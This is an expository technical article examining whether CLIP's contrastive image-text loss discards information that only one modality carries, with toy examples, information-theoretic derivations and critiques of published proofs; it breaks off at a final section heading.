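# Does contrastive image-text training discard modality-specific information, and what does that cost?

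## How CLIP is trained, and what counts as modality-specific information

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a method for training an image model and a text model together on pictures and their captions. OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), along with models trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. A trained CLIP model places pictures and sentences in one vector space, so that a photograph of a dog lies closer to "a photo of a dog" than to "a photo of a cat". A user can therefore classify a picture without labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification, by writing one sentence per class and picking the sentence nearest the picture. CLIP encoders have since become parts of larger systems. Stuart and Wolf (2026), in *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, list text-to-image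 generators among the uses, and *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) describes CLIP image encoders as basic components of many large vision-language models (language models that accept images as input).

A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. "A dog on a beach" gives no breed, no position in the frame and no time of day. CLIP's only training signal is which caption belongs to which picture, and many researchers have concluded that training discards the details captions omit. *Factorized Contrastive Learning* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) argues that standard contrastive learning discards information that only one modality carries, even when a task depends on it. *What to Align in Multimodal Contrastive Learning?* (Dufumier, Castillo Navarro and colleagues, 2024) argues that standard contrastive learning learns only what the modalities have in common. A weaker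 reading is that the loss may not reward keeping the unshared details, though an encoder can still keep many of them. Much of the disagreement in the literature is over whether training discards these details or just doesn't reward keeping them. Some of it is only about terminology, because different papers use "unique information" for different quantities.

### Two encoders and one loss

In the most widely used CLIP models, the image encoder is a vision transformer. It cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers where each vector can use information from all the others. The vectors for the patches are called patch features. One extra vector, which belongs to no patch, summarizes the whole picture, and a linear projection turns it into the final embedding. This embedding has 512 numbers in ViT-B/32, a common CLIP model,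 and 768 in the larger ViT-L/14. The text encoder also produces one final embedding per caption. CLIP scales both embeddings to length one, so their dot product is their cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1.

Training proceeds in batches of $N$ matching pairs; OpenAI used 32,768. The model computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ of every image $i$ with every caption $j$ in the batch. The loss then treats each image as a multiple-choice question with $N$ captions as the possible answers, and each caption as one with $N$ images:

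$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}\;-\;\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term is small when image $i$ scores higher with its own caption than with the other captions, and the second is small when caption $i$ scores higher with its own image than with the other images. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced the one-directional version, called InfoNCE, for models that predict later parts of a signal from earlier parts.

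The temperature $\tau$ sets how large a lead in similarity the true caption needs for the loss to be low. Suppose an image has similarity 0.30 with its true caption and 0.25 with a single false one. The loss for this comparison is $\log(1+e^{-0.05/\tau})$. At a temperature of 0.07, the loss is about 0.40 and the model gives the true caption a probability of 67 per cent. At 0.01, with the same embeddings, the loss is about 0.007 and the probability is above 99 per cent. The same lead gives a higher loss in a full batch. If all 32,767 false captions had similarity 0.25, the loss would be 5.4 at temperature 0.01 and 9.7 at 0.07, barely below the 10.4 from guessing at random. To bring the loss down to 0.007, the true caption would need a lead of about 0.15 at temperature 0.01 and 1.08 at 0.07, which is more than half the range of cosine similarity.

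CLIP learns the temperature along with the encoders. OpenAI started it at 0.07 and capped its inverse, the logit scale, at 100, which sets a minimum temperature of 0.01. Training lowers the temperature most of the way to that minimum. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports final temperatures of roughly 0.011 to 0.018 (logit scales of 92 to 57) across several dozen combinations of encoders and data. In *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026), which covers further training of an existing CLIP model, the loss stayed high for 3,000 steps at a temperature of 0.07 and converged best at 0.01.

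The temperature also determines how strongly each false caption affects the encoders, since the effect is proportional to $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is the caption's similarity to the image. At a temperature of 0.07, a false caption with similarity 0.25 has 8.5 times the effect of one with similarity 0.10; at 0.01, it has about three million times the effect. Nearly all the training signal from false captions then comes from the few that most resemble the true one, so the encoders have to learn the visual details that distinguish them. This signal does not train the encoders to represent a detail that no caption mentions and that is not correlated with anything captions mention.

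### What an image and its caption share

A toy dataset makes the terms exact. Each image shows one of four shapes in one of four colours, all sixteen combinations are equally likely, and each caption names only the shape. The mutual information of two variables is

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

and it measures how much knowing one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. With logarithms to base two the unit is the bit, and a choice among four equal options is worth two bits. A toy image holds four bits in all. Two of them, the shape, are shared with the caption. The other two, the colour, belong to the image alone.

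Which information is modality-specific therefore depends on both the images and their captions. If a random half of the captions also named the colour, image and caption would share three bits on average and only one bit would be specific to the image, even though the images were the same.

InfoNCE relates to mutual information through the ratio $p(\text{caption}\mid\text{image})/p(\text{caption})$, which measures how much likelier the caption is beside this image than in general. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that the loss is lowest when the exponentiated score is proportional to this ratio. In the toy data the ratio is 4 when the caption names the right shape and 0 when it does not, and it is the same for a red square as for a blue one. Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models*, analysed another contrastive loss, for classifying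 one pair at a time as real or shuffled, whose optimum is the logarithm of the same ratio. Using two separate encoders does not prevent CLIP from approximating the ratio, since Stuart and Wolf prove that this design can approximate any joint distribution of two modalities.

Van den Oord and colleagues derived the bound $I \ge \log N - \mathcal{L}$ from the ratio. In a batch of 32,768 pairs from the toy data, about 8,192 captions name the shape in a given image, and a model can do no better than chance at picking the actual partner among them. The best achievable loss is therefore $\log_2 8192$, or 13 bits. Since $\log_2 32768$ is 15, the bound gives 2 bits, which is exactly the information the image and caption share.

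The common description of CLIP as maximising mutual information is imprecise in two ways. First, the InfoNCE loss cannot fall below zero, so its estimate of mutual information cannot exceed $\log N$, where $N$ is the batch size, as *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) points out. At CLIP's batch size the limit is 15 bits, and a detailed caption may well share more than that with its image. Second, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. They built a corrected version that is accurate, but it did not improve the features on later tasks. They attribute the benefit of InfoNCE to learning density ratios. A proof that assumes maximal mutual information therefore applies to an idealised CLIP.

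According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), part of the CLIP objective is that two images with similar descriptions should get similar features. OpenAI similarly found that its own model gave almost identical embeddings to different objects that people would describe alike. However, even a small difference between two embeddings can be enough for another model to identify how the pictures differ.

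### Redundant, unique and synergistic parts

Whether a missing colour matters depends on the task, so much of the literature measures information about some target $Y$, such as a class label. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way of dividing up what several sources reveal about a target, partial information decomposition. For an image $X_1$ and a text $X_2$ it reads

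$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=R+U_1+U_2+S$$

Here $R$ is redundant information, which either source provides. $U_1$ and $U_2$ are unique information, which only the image or only the text provides. $S$ is synergy, which appears only when both are present.

In the toy data, if the target is the shape, $R$ is two bits and the other terms are zero. If it is the colour, $U_1$ is two bits and the rest are zero. If it is both, $R$ and $U_1$ are two bits each. An example of synergy requires a different task. Let the image be a red or a blue square, let the text be the word "red" or "blue" chosen by an independent coin toss, and let the target be whether the two disagree. This is the exclusive-or function, Williams and Beer's own example of synergy. Neither the image nor the word alone gives any information about the target, but together they determine it, so $S$ is one bit and the other terms are zero. Because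 the image and text share no information, a contrastive loss has nothing to match them by.

In these examples, ordinary mutual information and the requirement that no term be negative are enough to determine the values. In general, though, there are only three equations for the four unknowns, namely the identity above, $I(X_1;Y)=R+U_1$ and $I(X_2;Y)=R+U_2$, so one of the terms needs its own definition. Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, found serious flaws in Williams and Beer's measure of redundancy and proposed another, based on the idea that unique information must be useful in some decision. The amount of synergy estimated from real data depends on which definition the researcher chose.

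The vocabulary is also easy to misread. Conditional mutual information, $I(X_1;Y\mid X_2)$, is what the image adds about the target once the text is known, and it equals $U_1+S$. Liang and colleagues call this quantity unique information, so their "unique" includes synergy. Their shared term equals $R-S$, where $S$ is synergy, but they write the shared term itself as $S$. On the red-and-blue disagreement task, their scheme gives one bit of unique information to each modality and minus one bit of shared information, whereas partial information decomposition gives one bit of synergy.

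*Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) divides up the information in the data without reference to a task. It assumes that three kinds of factors underlie each image-text pair: content, which is the same in both modalities; style, which influences both but may differ between them; and factors specific to each modality. In the toy data, shape is content and colour is specific to the image. Colour would be style if the captions named it but sometimes got it wrong. Real captions contain a lot of this partly shared information, which a simple split into shared and unshared hides.

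Contrastive training has a good theoretical excuse for ignoring colour, the assumption of multi-view redundancy. It requires that, for some small $\varepsilon$,

$$I(X_1;Y\mid X_2)\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad I(X_2;Y\mid X_1)\le\varepsilon$$

This means that either modality alone contains nearly all the information the task needs. The toy data meet this condition with $\varepsilon=0$ when the target is the shape, but fall short by two bits when the target is the colour.

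Tosh and colleagues state the assumption in terms of prediction error and prove that, where it holds, a linear model on top of contrastive features is nearly as good as the best possible predictor that sees both views. Their proof uses a two-step strategy that infers the caption from the image, then predicts the label from the inferred caption. If $\varepsilon_X$ and $\varepsilon_Z$ are the mean squared errors that come from using only the image or only the caption, this strategy has an error of at most $(\sqrt{\varepsilon_X}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_Z})^2$. Suppose the label is 1 for red objects and 0 for all others. The image alone gives no error. The caption alone allows only a constant guess of one quarter, with an error of 0.19, and the two-step strategy has the same error. The theorem guarantees little where redundancy fails, and it does not show that colour is missing from the features. Theorems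 that do show this need further assumptions about what the encoder learns.

How often redundancy fails in practice has to be measured. Liang and colleagues cite medical sensors and robots' force sensors as cases where each modality has unique information that a task needs, and cartoons with figurative captions as a case where image and text share little information. For ordinary photographs, whether redundancy holds depends on the task, because a caption usually identifies the main object but seldom indicates how far away it is.

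### Finding information in features

Researchers usually use a linear probe to test whether a representation contains some property. They freeze the encoder, collect its features for a set of labelled images and train a linear model to predict the label from them. If the probe does well on new images, the representation contains the property, and a weighted sum of the features is enough to recover it.

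A failed probe is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because a more flexible probe might still find the information. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a contrastive model on speech and probed it for phones, the individual sounds of speech. A linear probe got 64.6 per cent right. A probe with one hidden layer got 72.5 per cent from the same features, close to the 74.6 per cent of a network trained end to end on the labels. The linear result alone would have led researchers to underestimate how much information about phones the features held.

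A successful probe shows that a property is present in the features, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a toy encoder builds each image embedding from a shape block of length 0.8 and a colour block of length 0.6, while each caption embedding has a shape block of length 1 in the same direction as its image's and zeros for colour. If the four shape vectors are perpendicular, every image scores 0.8 with its own caption and 0 with captions for other shapes. A probe can recover the colour perfectly, even though colour has no effect on these scores. To test whether the model uses a property, a researcher has to change the features, for instance by erasing the colour block, and see whether any output changes.

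The same encoder would fail at zero-shot colour classification, because the embedding of the word "red" has no component in the colour block. (Real CLIP models also keep image and text embeddings apart, a separation called the modality gap.) So when a system built on CLIP gets a colour wrong, we can't tell from the failure alone which of four possible causes is responsible.

| Explanation | How it would look in the toy data | Evidence that points to it |
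|---|---|---|
| The information is absent from the features | Red and blue squares get identical features | Linear and nonlinear probes stay at chance, even with plenty of labelled data |
| It is present but not matched to text | Images have a colour block that the word "red" does not point into | A probe succeeds where zero-shot classification fails |
| It is present but the later model does not use it | A language model receives the colour block and answers wrongly | A probe succeeds on the very features that the language model receives |
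| Both modalities had it and training still did not pick it up | Captions name the colour, yet the encoder registers only shape | Probes fail although the training captions contain the property |

Probes alone cannot distinguish an unshared property that training dropped from a shared one that it never learned. If colour is missing from the features, for example, we have to check whether the training captions mentioned it. Shared information can go unlearned because the loss requires only enough of it to match the images and captions in a batch. If a batch has four pairs with four different shapes, an encoder can bring the loss close to zero using shape alone, even if every caption also names the colour. In the toy data, a large batch removes this shortcut. Real captions may share far more with their images than the 15 bits needed to distinguish 32,768 pairs, so an encoder might match even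 a batch of that size correctly using only part of the shared information.

OpenAI's results are weak evidence that CLIP's image features contain information that isn't matched to text. On most of the datasets in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, zero-shot classification scored 10 to 25 percentage points below a linear probe on the same model. Other differences between the two methods may also contribute to this gap. The probe learns from labelled examples, which also show it where the dataset draws the line between classes, and it reads features from before the projection to the final embedding.

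The choice of layer matters because the contrastive loss applies directly only to the final embedding. It affects the patch features through their contribution to that embedding. For an image 224 pixels wide, ViT-L/14 produces 256 patch features, which may hold details of layout or texture that the 768-number final embedding does not. Zero-shot classification and image search use the final embedding, while vision-language models and systems that label every pixel commonly use the patch features. A theorem about the final embedding therefore does not establish what information the patch features contain, and a vision-language model's ability to name colours correctly is not evidence that the final embedding contains colour information.

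## What the objective rewards, and what proofs of information loss assume

The CLIP loss depends on the two encoders only through the similarity scores they produce for each image-caption pair. For idealised data, the scores that minimise the loss ignore every detail that captions leave out. However, many different embeddings produce these same scores, and some keep the omitted details in full. A proof that contrastive training loses information therefore needs a further assumption, and the published proofs rely on quite different ones.

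### The scores that minimise the loss

Write $g(x,y)$ for the score of image $x$ with caption $y$, which in CLIP is their cosine similarity divided by the temperature. A set of scores amounts to a prediction of which captions go with each image:

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{g(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}p(y')\,e^{g(x,y')}}$$

The prediction starts from how common each caption is and raises or lowers its probability according to the score. As the batch grows, the image-to-caption half of the loss approaches the following quantity, apart from a constant that depends only on the batch size:

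$$-I(X;Y)+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,q(y\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a predicted distribution is from the true one and equals zero only when the two agree. The encoders don't affect the first term, so training can lower the loss only by making the predictions more accurate. Stuart and Wolf use this form of the loss to treat CLIP as a method for estimating probability distributions.

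The predictions are exactly right when $g(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}+c(x)$. The extra amount $c(x)$ can be anything, because adding the same number to all of an image's scores leaves its predictions unchanged. The caption-to-image half of the loss has the same solution with an extra amount that depends on the caption instead. If every image has some chance of appearing with every caption, both halves reach their minimum together only when the extra amount is one constant for all pairs:

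$$g^*(x,y)=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+\text{constant}$$

The logarithm of the ratio that van den Oord and colleagues identified is called the pair's pointwise mutual information, and its average over real pairs is the ordinary mutual information. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) states this result for the two-directional loss that CLIP uses.

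In the toy data, captions name one of four shapes and never the colour. Wrong captions never occur, so their pointwise mutual information with the image is minus infinity. A few caption errors make it finite. Suppose 97 per cent of captions name the right shape, and each of the three wrong shapes appears 1 per cent of the time. With natural logarithms, the pointwise mutual information is then $\log(0.97/0.25)=1.36$ for the right shape and $\log(0.01/0.25)=-3.22$ for a wrong one, a difference of 4.57. Colour again affects neither value. If an encoder pair represents the four shapes by four perpendicular unit vectors, the same for images and captions, the similarity is 1 for matching shapes and 0 for different ones. At a temperature of 0.219 the scores differ by 4.57, so these encoders reach the lowest possible loss without representing colour.

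Encoding colour therefore does not lower the loss. In fact, the loss is lowest only when colour has no effect on the scores, since any effect would make some predictions worse. However, this constrains only the scores, and an embedding can contain a property that does not affect them.

Real encoders may not reach these ideal scores. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) objects that pointwise mutual information is minus infinity for pairs that never occur together, which a bounded similarity cannot match, and concludes that good representations probably do not depend on learning this quantity. The objection is weaker at CLIP's temperatures, because cosine similarity divided by 0.01 ranges from −100 to 100, which allows enormous differences in probability. Stuart and Wolf's approximation theorem also holds for unit-length embeddings, provided that the temperature is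 learnable and the embeddings have enough dimensions.

How many dimensions are enough depends on the data. Stuart and Wolf construct two variables, each a single number between −1 and 1, with the pointwise mutual information

$$\cos\big(\pi(x_1-x_2)\big)+\cos\big(2\pi(x_1-x_2)\big)$$

Four-dimensional embeddings built from sines and cosines reproduce this exactly at a temperature of one half. With fewer than four dimensions, some error remains no matter how flexible the encoders are. Representing the information shared by a pair can therefore take more dimensions than the inputs have. Whether CLIP's 512 or 768 dimensions can hold anything beyond the shared information is an empirical question.

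Uesaka and colleagues also bound the loss of a linear classifier that uses the image embeddings. They assign a set of captions to each class and build the classifier from each set's average caption embedding, much as zero-shot classification does. If the scores are ideal, the classifier's loss exceeds that of the best possible classifier by at most the sum of two terms. The first measures how far the probabilities of the caption sets, given the image, differ from the true class probabilities. The second measures how much information the image provides about which caption it has once the set is known. If the scores differ from the ideal by at most $\Delta$ for every pair, the classifier's loss changes by at most $2\Delta$.

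For shape, with error-free captions, both terms are zero. For colour, the first term is at least two bits whichever caption sets are chosen. Guessing also gives a loss of two bits, so the theorem guarantees nothing about colour. It also doesn't show that colour is missing, because it only gives an upper bound on the error of one particular classifier, and another might do better.

### Keeping colour without changing the loss

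A short derivation, separate from the published proofs, shows that an encoder can reach the same minimum and keep colour in full. Let $u$ give each shape a unit vector and $v$ give each colour a unit vector, and let the embeddings be

$$f(\text{image})=\big(\sqrt{1-b^2}\;u(\text{shape}),\;\; b\,v(\text{colour})\big),\qquad t(\text{caption})=\big(u(\text{shape}),\;0\big)$$

This is the encoder from the discussion of linear probes, where $b$ was 0.6, with the share of colour now free to vary. The colour block still adds nothing to any similarity, but it shortens the shape block, which multiplies every similarity by $\sqrt{1-b^2}$. If the temperature falls by the same factor, each score returns to its former value:

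$$\frac{\sqrt{1-b^2}\;u(\text{shape})\cdot u(\text{shape}')}{\sqrt{1-b^2}\;\tau}=\frac{u(\text{shape})\cdot u(\text{shape}')}{\tau}$$

With $b^2=0.5$, the temperature has to fall from 0.020 to 0.0141, or from 0.219 to 0.155 in the toy data with caption errors. In every batch, the loss is then exactly the same as for the encoder that ignores colour, and a linear probe can read the colour without error. Stuart and Wolf use a similar method for another purpose. Their proof for embeddings of length one adds a padding dimension and rescales the temperature to offset the padding's effect on the similarities.

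The embedding holds the same amount of colour information for any $b$ above zero, as long as nothing adds noise to it. At $b^2=0.01$, the similarities shrink by only half a per cent, and the embedding still holds both bits of colour. A small $b$ would make those bits harder to recover using a probe with limited precision or little training data, but a theorem stated in terms of mutual information does not capture that difference.

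A loss based on distance behaves differently. The squared distance between an image embedding and the embedding of its caption is

$$\|f-t\|^2=2-2\sqrt{1-b^2}$$

which is 0.59 at $b^2=0.5$ and 0.01 at $b^2=0.01$. A change of temperature leaves the distance as it was, and only $b=0$ brings it to zero. Several of the proofs of information loss concern objectives of this kind.

The two encoders tie exactly only under certain conditions. The embedding needs dimensions that the shared information does not use; otherwise colour and shape have to use some of the same directions, which changes the scores. Colour must take up the same share of the embedding for every image, because the caption-to-image half of the loss compares different images with one caption. Training must also be able to lower the temperature. At a fixed temperature of 0.219, raising $b^2$ from 0 to 0.5 increases the loss in the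 toy data by 0.04, compared with 1.22 of shared information in the same units.

CLIP's minimum temperature of 0.01 caps the inverse temperature at 100, which limits how much of an image embedding can encode colour without raising the loss. If a model that didn't encode colour had ended training at an inverse temperature of 57, the lowest value reported earlier, it could have used 68 per cent of the squared length of each image embedding for colour before reaching the cap. A model at 92, the highest value, could have used 15 per cent. Beyond that point, using more of the embedding for colour raises the loss by an amount that depends on how close the competing captions are. In the earlier example with similarities of 0.30 and 0.25, using half of the squared length for colour shrinks the true caption's lead from 0.05 to 0.035 and, at a temperature of 0.01, raises the loss from 0.007 to 0.029.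 With the toy data's perpendicular shapes, the same change raises the loss by less than $10^{-30}$.

So CLIP's loss doesn't reward encoding details that the image and text don't share, and it can penalise them indirectly because they take up room. This doesn't determine which of the equally good encoders training will find. Stuart and Wolf's theorems don't determine it either, because they concern what the encoders can represent, not what optimisation does with them.

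### Sufficient and minimal representations

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck*, give this distinction formal names. They divide each input into an essence $Y$, which is everything the two modalities have in common, and a nuisance $N$, which is everything else in that modality. An embedding $Z$ of an input $X$ is sufficient if it keeps the whole essence and minimal if it keeps none of the nuisance:

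$$\text{sufficient: } I(Z;Y)=I(X;Y)\qquad\qquad \text{minimal: } I(Z;N)=0$$

In the toy data with error-free captions, shape is the essence and colour is the image's nuisance. An image embedding with a colour block is sufficient but not minimal. Nuisance information can still be useful, for example to a user who wants to sort pictures by colour.

Almudévar and colleagues argue that InfoNCE tends to produce sufficient embeddings because lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the two embeddings. That mutual information is in turn a lower bound on how much of the essence each embedding holds. The loss puts no condition on $I(Z;N)$, so nothing makes the embeddings minimal. The argument for sufficiency is subject to the known weaknesses of InfoNCE as a measure of mutual information. The point about minimality doesn't depend on the bound, since the embeddings in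 the colour-block example reach the minimum of the loss while keeping all of the nuisance.

To get minimal embeddings, they add a second term to the loss. In its general form, this term is the divergence between the distributions of the image embedding and the caption embedding of a pair, when both encoders add some random noise. If the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in all directions, the term is proportional to the squared distance between the two means, and the complete loss is

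$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}}+\beta\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\mu_{\text{image}}-\mu_{\text{caption}}\|^2$$

The added term is $0.59\beta$ for the encoder that uses half of its squared length for colour, and zero for the same encoder without colour. The objective therefore now penalises encoding colour for any positive $\beta$.

The divergence is an upper bound on $I(Z_{\text{image}};X_{\text{image}}\mid X_{\text{caption}})$, the information the image embedding holds about the image beyond what is in the caption. In deriving the term, Almudévar and colleagues state that the divergence bounds all the information the embedding holds about the image, which is not true in general. If two encoders add the same noise to the vector for the shape, their divergence is zero, yet a user can still recover the shape from the image embedding. The weaker bound is enough for their purpose, since they aim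 to remove only the nuisance.

They also connect nuisance with misalignment between the modalities. They measure alignment by centred kernel alignment, a number between 0 and 1 that compares the pattern of similarities among the image embeddings with the pattern among the caption embeddings. According to an informal version of their theorem, if the two patterns agree perfectly, neither embedding contains any nuisance. In the example with $b^2=0.5$ and perpendicular colour vectors, the embeddings score only 0.71 even though CLIP's loss is at its minimum. Minimising InfoNCE therefore doesn't guarantee perfect alignment in this sense.

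A survey by Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy*, agrees that InfoNCE does not enforce minimality. It also reports an opposing argument by Ji and colleagues, who give a proposition and a proof sketch that CLIP approximately discards what the modalities do not share. Any exact version of that claim would need a condition that rules out free directions such as the colour block.

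### Proofs that assume little unshared information is there

Some of the results that papers cite for information loss put the loss, or its irrelevance, into their premises. Lemma 1 of Dufumier and colleagues is a clear case. It states that under multi-view redundancy, contrastive learning across modalities can learn only the redundant information $R$ about a target. The proof adds up the two quantities that the redundancy assumption limits:

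$$I(X_1;Y\mid X_2)+I(X_2;Y\mid X_1)=U_1+U_2+2S<2\varepsilon$$

Since none of the terms is negative, the unique parts $U_1$ and $U_2$ and the synergy $S$ must all be small, and $R$ is nearly all the information about the target. The proof doesn't involve an encoder or a loss function, so it shows that any training method, contrastive or not, has almost nothing else to learn about such a target. When the target is colour, the assumption fails and the lemma doesn't apply.

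Liang and colleagues take the opposite case in *Factorized Contrastive Learning*, where the task does need unshared information. As Thoreau, Levillain and Derksen (2025) point out in *Can multimodal representation learning by alignment preserve modality-specific information?*, the proof that standard contrastive learning is then suboptimal also assumes

$$I(Z_1;Y\mid X_2)=I(Z_2;Y\mid X_1)=0$$

In words, once we know the caption, the image embedding adds nothing about the target, and the same holds with the roles exchanged. The loss of information follows almost at once. Because $Z_2$ is computed from $X_2$,

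$$I(Z_1,Z_2;Y)\le I(Z_1,X_2;Y)=I(X_2;Y)+I(Z_1;Y\mid X_2)=I(X_2;Y)$$

so the two embeddings together can tell no more about the target than the caption does. For colour that is nothing. But the assumption that $I(Z_1;Y\mid X_2)$ is zero already says that the image embedding contains no colour, and the encoder with a colour block violates it by two bits while reaching the same loss.

Choi and Kwak (2026) take the same step in *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations*. They describe each input as a shared factor plus its own independent factor, and prove that the mutual information between the inputs equals the entropy of the shared factor. They conclude that the contrastive objective gives no theoretical incentive to preserve the other factors. So far the argument agrees with the derivation from pointwise mutual information. They then assume that the learned embeddings depend on the inputs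 only through the shared factor, and prove from this that the embeddings lose information whenever a task needs more than that factor. Their objective is the information each embedding holds about the other modality, summed over both directions. In the toy data its maximum is four bits, two in each direction. An encoder with a colour block also reaches four bits, so the assumption about the embeddings does not follow from maximising the objective.

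Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) reason similarly in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, which concerns contrastive learning between two views of the same data. They assume that such training approximately yields a minimal sufficient representation, and prove that this representation is inadequate for tasks that depend on unshared information. The proof is sound, because an embedding that is minimal in this sense contains no unshared information, such as colour, for a classifier to recover. It is still an open question whether CLIP's training approximately yields a minimal sufficient representation.

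Trained models may still lose information as the proofs predict. The training objective does not fully determine what a network learns, and an encoder may well fail to keep details that the objective does not reward. But the proofs are not evidence that this happens, because they assume it.

### Objectives that penalise unshared information

Two other proofs do derive the loss of information from the objective, but their objectives contain a penalty that CLIP's lacks. Shihata (2026), in *Asymmetric Multimodal Learning*, considers encoders that maximise

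$$I(Z_1;Z_2)-\beta\big[I(Z_1;X_1)+I(Z_2;X_2)\big]$$

The $\beta$ term is a compression penalty on all the information each embedding keeps about its input. Let $S$ be the true state behind the two inputs, here the shape and the colour. Shihata rewrites the objective in terms of what the embeddings reveal about $S$. Redundant information then has a weight of $1-2\beta$, unique information $-\beta$, synergy $-1$, and noise unrelated to $S$ $-\beta$. For any $\beta$ between 0 and one half, the objective therefore rewards redundant information and penalizes unique information.

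In the toy data, whether the objective penalises unique information depends on $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, embeddings that hold only the shape score $2-0.1(2+2)=1.6$ bits. If the image embedding also holds the colour, the score falls to $2-0.1(4+2)=1.4$ bits. At $\beta=0$ both score 2 bits, because unique information then has zero weight. InfoNCE has no explicit compression term, so CLIP is closest to the $\beta=0$ case, where the result about unique information no longer holds.

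A corollary in the same paper states that alignment destroys all unique and synergistic information. It requires either that $I(Z_i;X_i\mid X_{\neq i})$ goes to zero, meaning neither embedding retains anything the other modality lacks, or that the two embeddings of a pair are exactly equal. Equality does force colour out of the image embedding when the caption doesn't mention it, because the caption's embedding can't vary with colour. But CLIP's loss rewards a true pair for being closer than the false pairs, and it can reach its minimum with the two embeddings of each pair well apart.

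Daunhawer and colleagues prove a more detailed result, also from exact equality. Their Theorem 1 says that contrastive learning recovers the content factors, those the modalities share exactly, up to an invertible transformation. The embedding then depends on all of the content and on nothing else, although a single output need not correspond to a single factor. The loss in the theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_1(x_1)-g_2(x_2)\|-\tfrac12\big[H(g_1(x_1))+H(g_2(x_2))\big]$$

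Here $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the encoders, and $H$ is the entropy of their outputs, which is highest when the outputs spread evenly over the available space. This loss approximates InfoNCE for very large batches if the similarity is a negative squared distance and the temperature is fixed at one. CLIP instead uses cosine similarity and a learned temperature.

The proof first constructs encoders that reach the minimum. These encoders extract the content factors and transform them to spread evenly over a cube with one dimension per factor. The two embeddings of a pair are then equal and the entropy is maximal, so the loss is zero. Any other encoders with zero loss must also produce equal embeddings for every pair. If the image encoder depended on a factor found only in images, the two embeddings would differ for some set of pairs with positive probability, because that factor varies independently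 of the text. This would contradict the equality. An existing result also rules out dependence on factors that change between the modalities. Finally, smoothness and the even spread of the outputs imply that the map from content to embedding is invertible.

The theorem also requires the number of outputs to equal the number of content factors, and its result can fail without this condition. Suppose each encoder has one extra output. If both encoders compute all their outputs from content alone, the outputs lie on a surface within a higher-dimensional cube, so their entropy is minus infinity and the loss is infinite. If each encoder instead fills the extra output with a factor from its own modality, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the entropy returns to its maximum of zero. The two embeddings then differ only in the extra output, by one third on average, so the loss is one third. Minimizing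 the loss with an extra output therefore requires the embedding to include something the modalities don't share.

CLIP's embedding has hundreds of dimensions, and nobody matches that number to a known number of shared factors. The limiting loss may describe ordinary training poorly when the embedding is too large, because Daunhawer and colleagues found that larger embeddings trained with the usual loss still kept little image-specific information. The theorem also assumes that all factors are continuous and that the content is identical in both modalities of every pair. The toy shapes violate the first assumption, and real captions violate the second because they contain errors and omissions.

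### A limited number of dimensions

Thoreau and colleagues study satellite data, where one sensor may provide more information about tree height and another about leaf chemistry. Their theorem concerns linear encoders that produce $K$ numbers per input. Training minimises the error in predicting a separate set of targets from each modality, plus $\lambda$ times an alignment loss. The alignment loss is the squared error in predicting the second modality's embedding from the first's with a learned matrix. The second encoder must be optimal for its own targets.

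The theorem also assumes that the second modality predicts its own targets well and contains little information about the first modality's targets. Under these assumptions, the first encoder cannot minimise both its prediction loss and the alignment loss. Its embedding then predicts the first modality's targets less well than the raw data do.

To see where the conflict comes from, let the first modality consist of two independent numbers, $a$ and $b$, with equal variance, and let the second consist of $a$ alone. The first modality's target is $b$, while alignment depends on $a$. If the embedding has only one output, the shares of variance it can explain in $a$ and $b$ add up to one. Alignment therefore fails completely if the output is all $b$, and predicting $b$ fails if the output is all $a$. A second output would remove the conflict, because the embedding could then hold both numbers and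 the learned matrix could ignore $b$.

In this theorem, unlike those that assume equal embeddings, unshared information is harmless in itself. The loss comes from competition for the $K$ available dimensions. The proof assumes that the first encoder succeeds at both tasks, then shows that the same $K$ directions would have to serve both. The result applies to CLIP only to the extent that CLIP's embedding has too few dimensions for the information it must encode. Thoreau and colleagues acknowledge that alignment by regression differs from the usual contrastive losses and is perhaps closer to methods that predict one embedding from another. Unlike CLIP's encoders, theirs also learn from labelled targets.

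### Does a falling temperature remove unshared dimensions?

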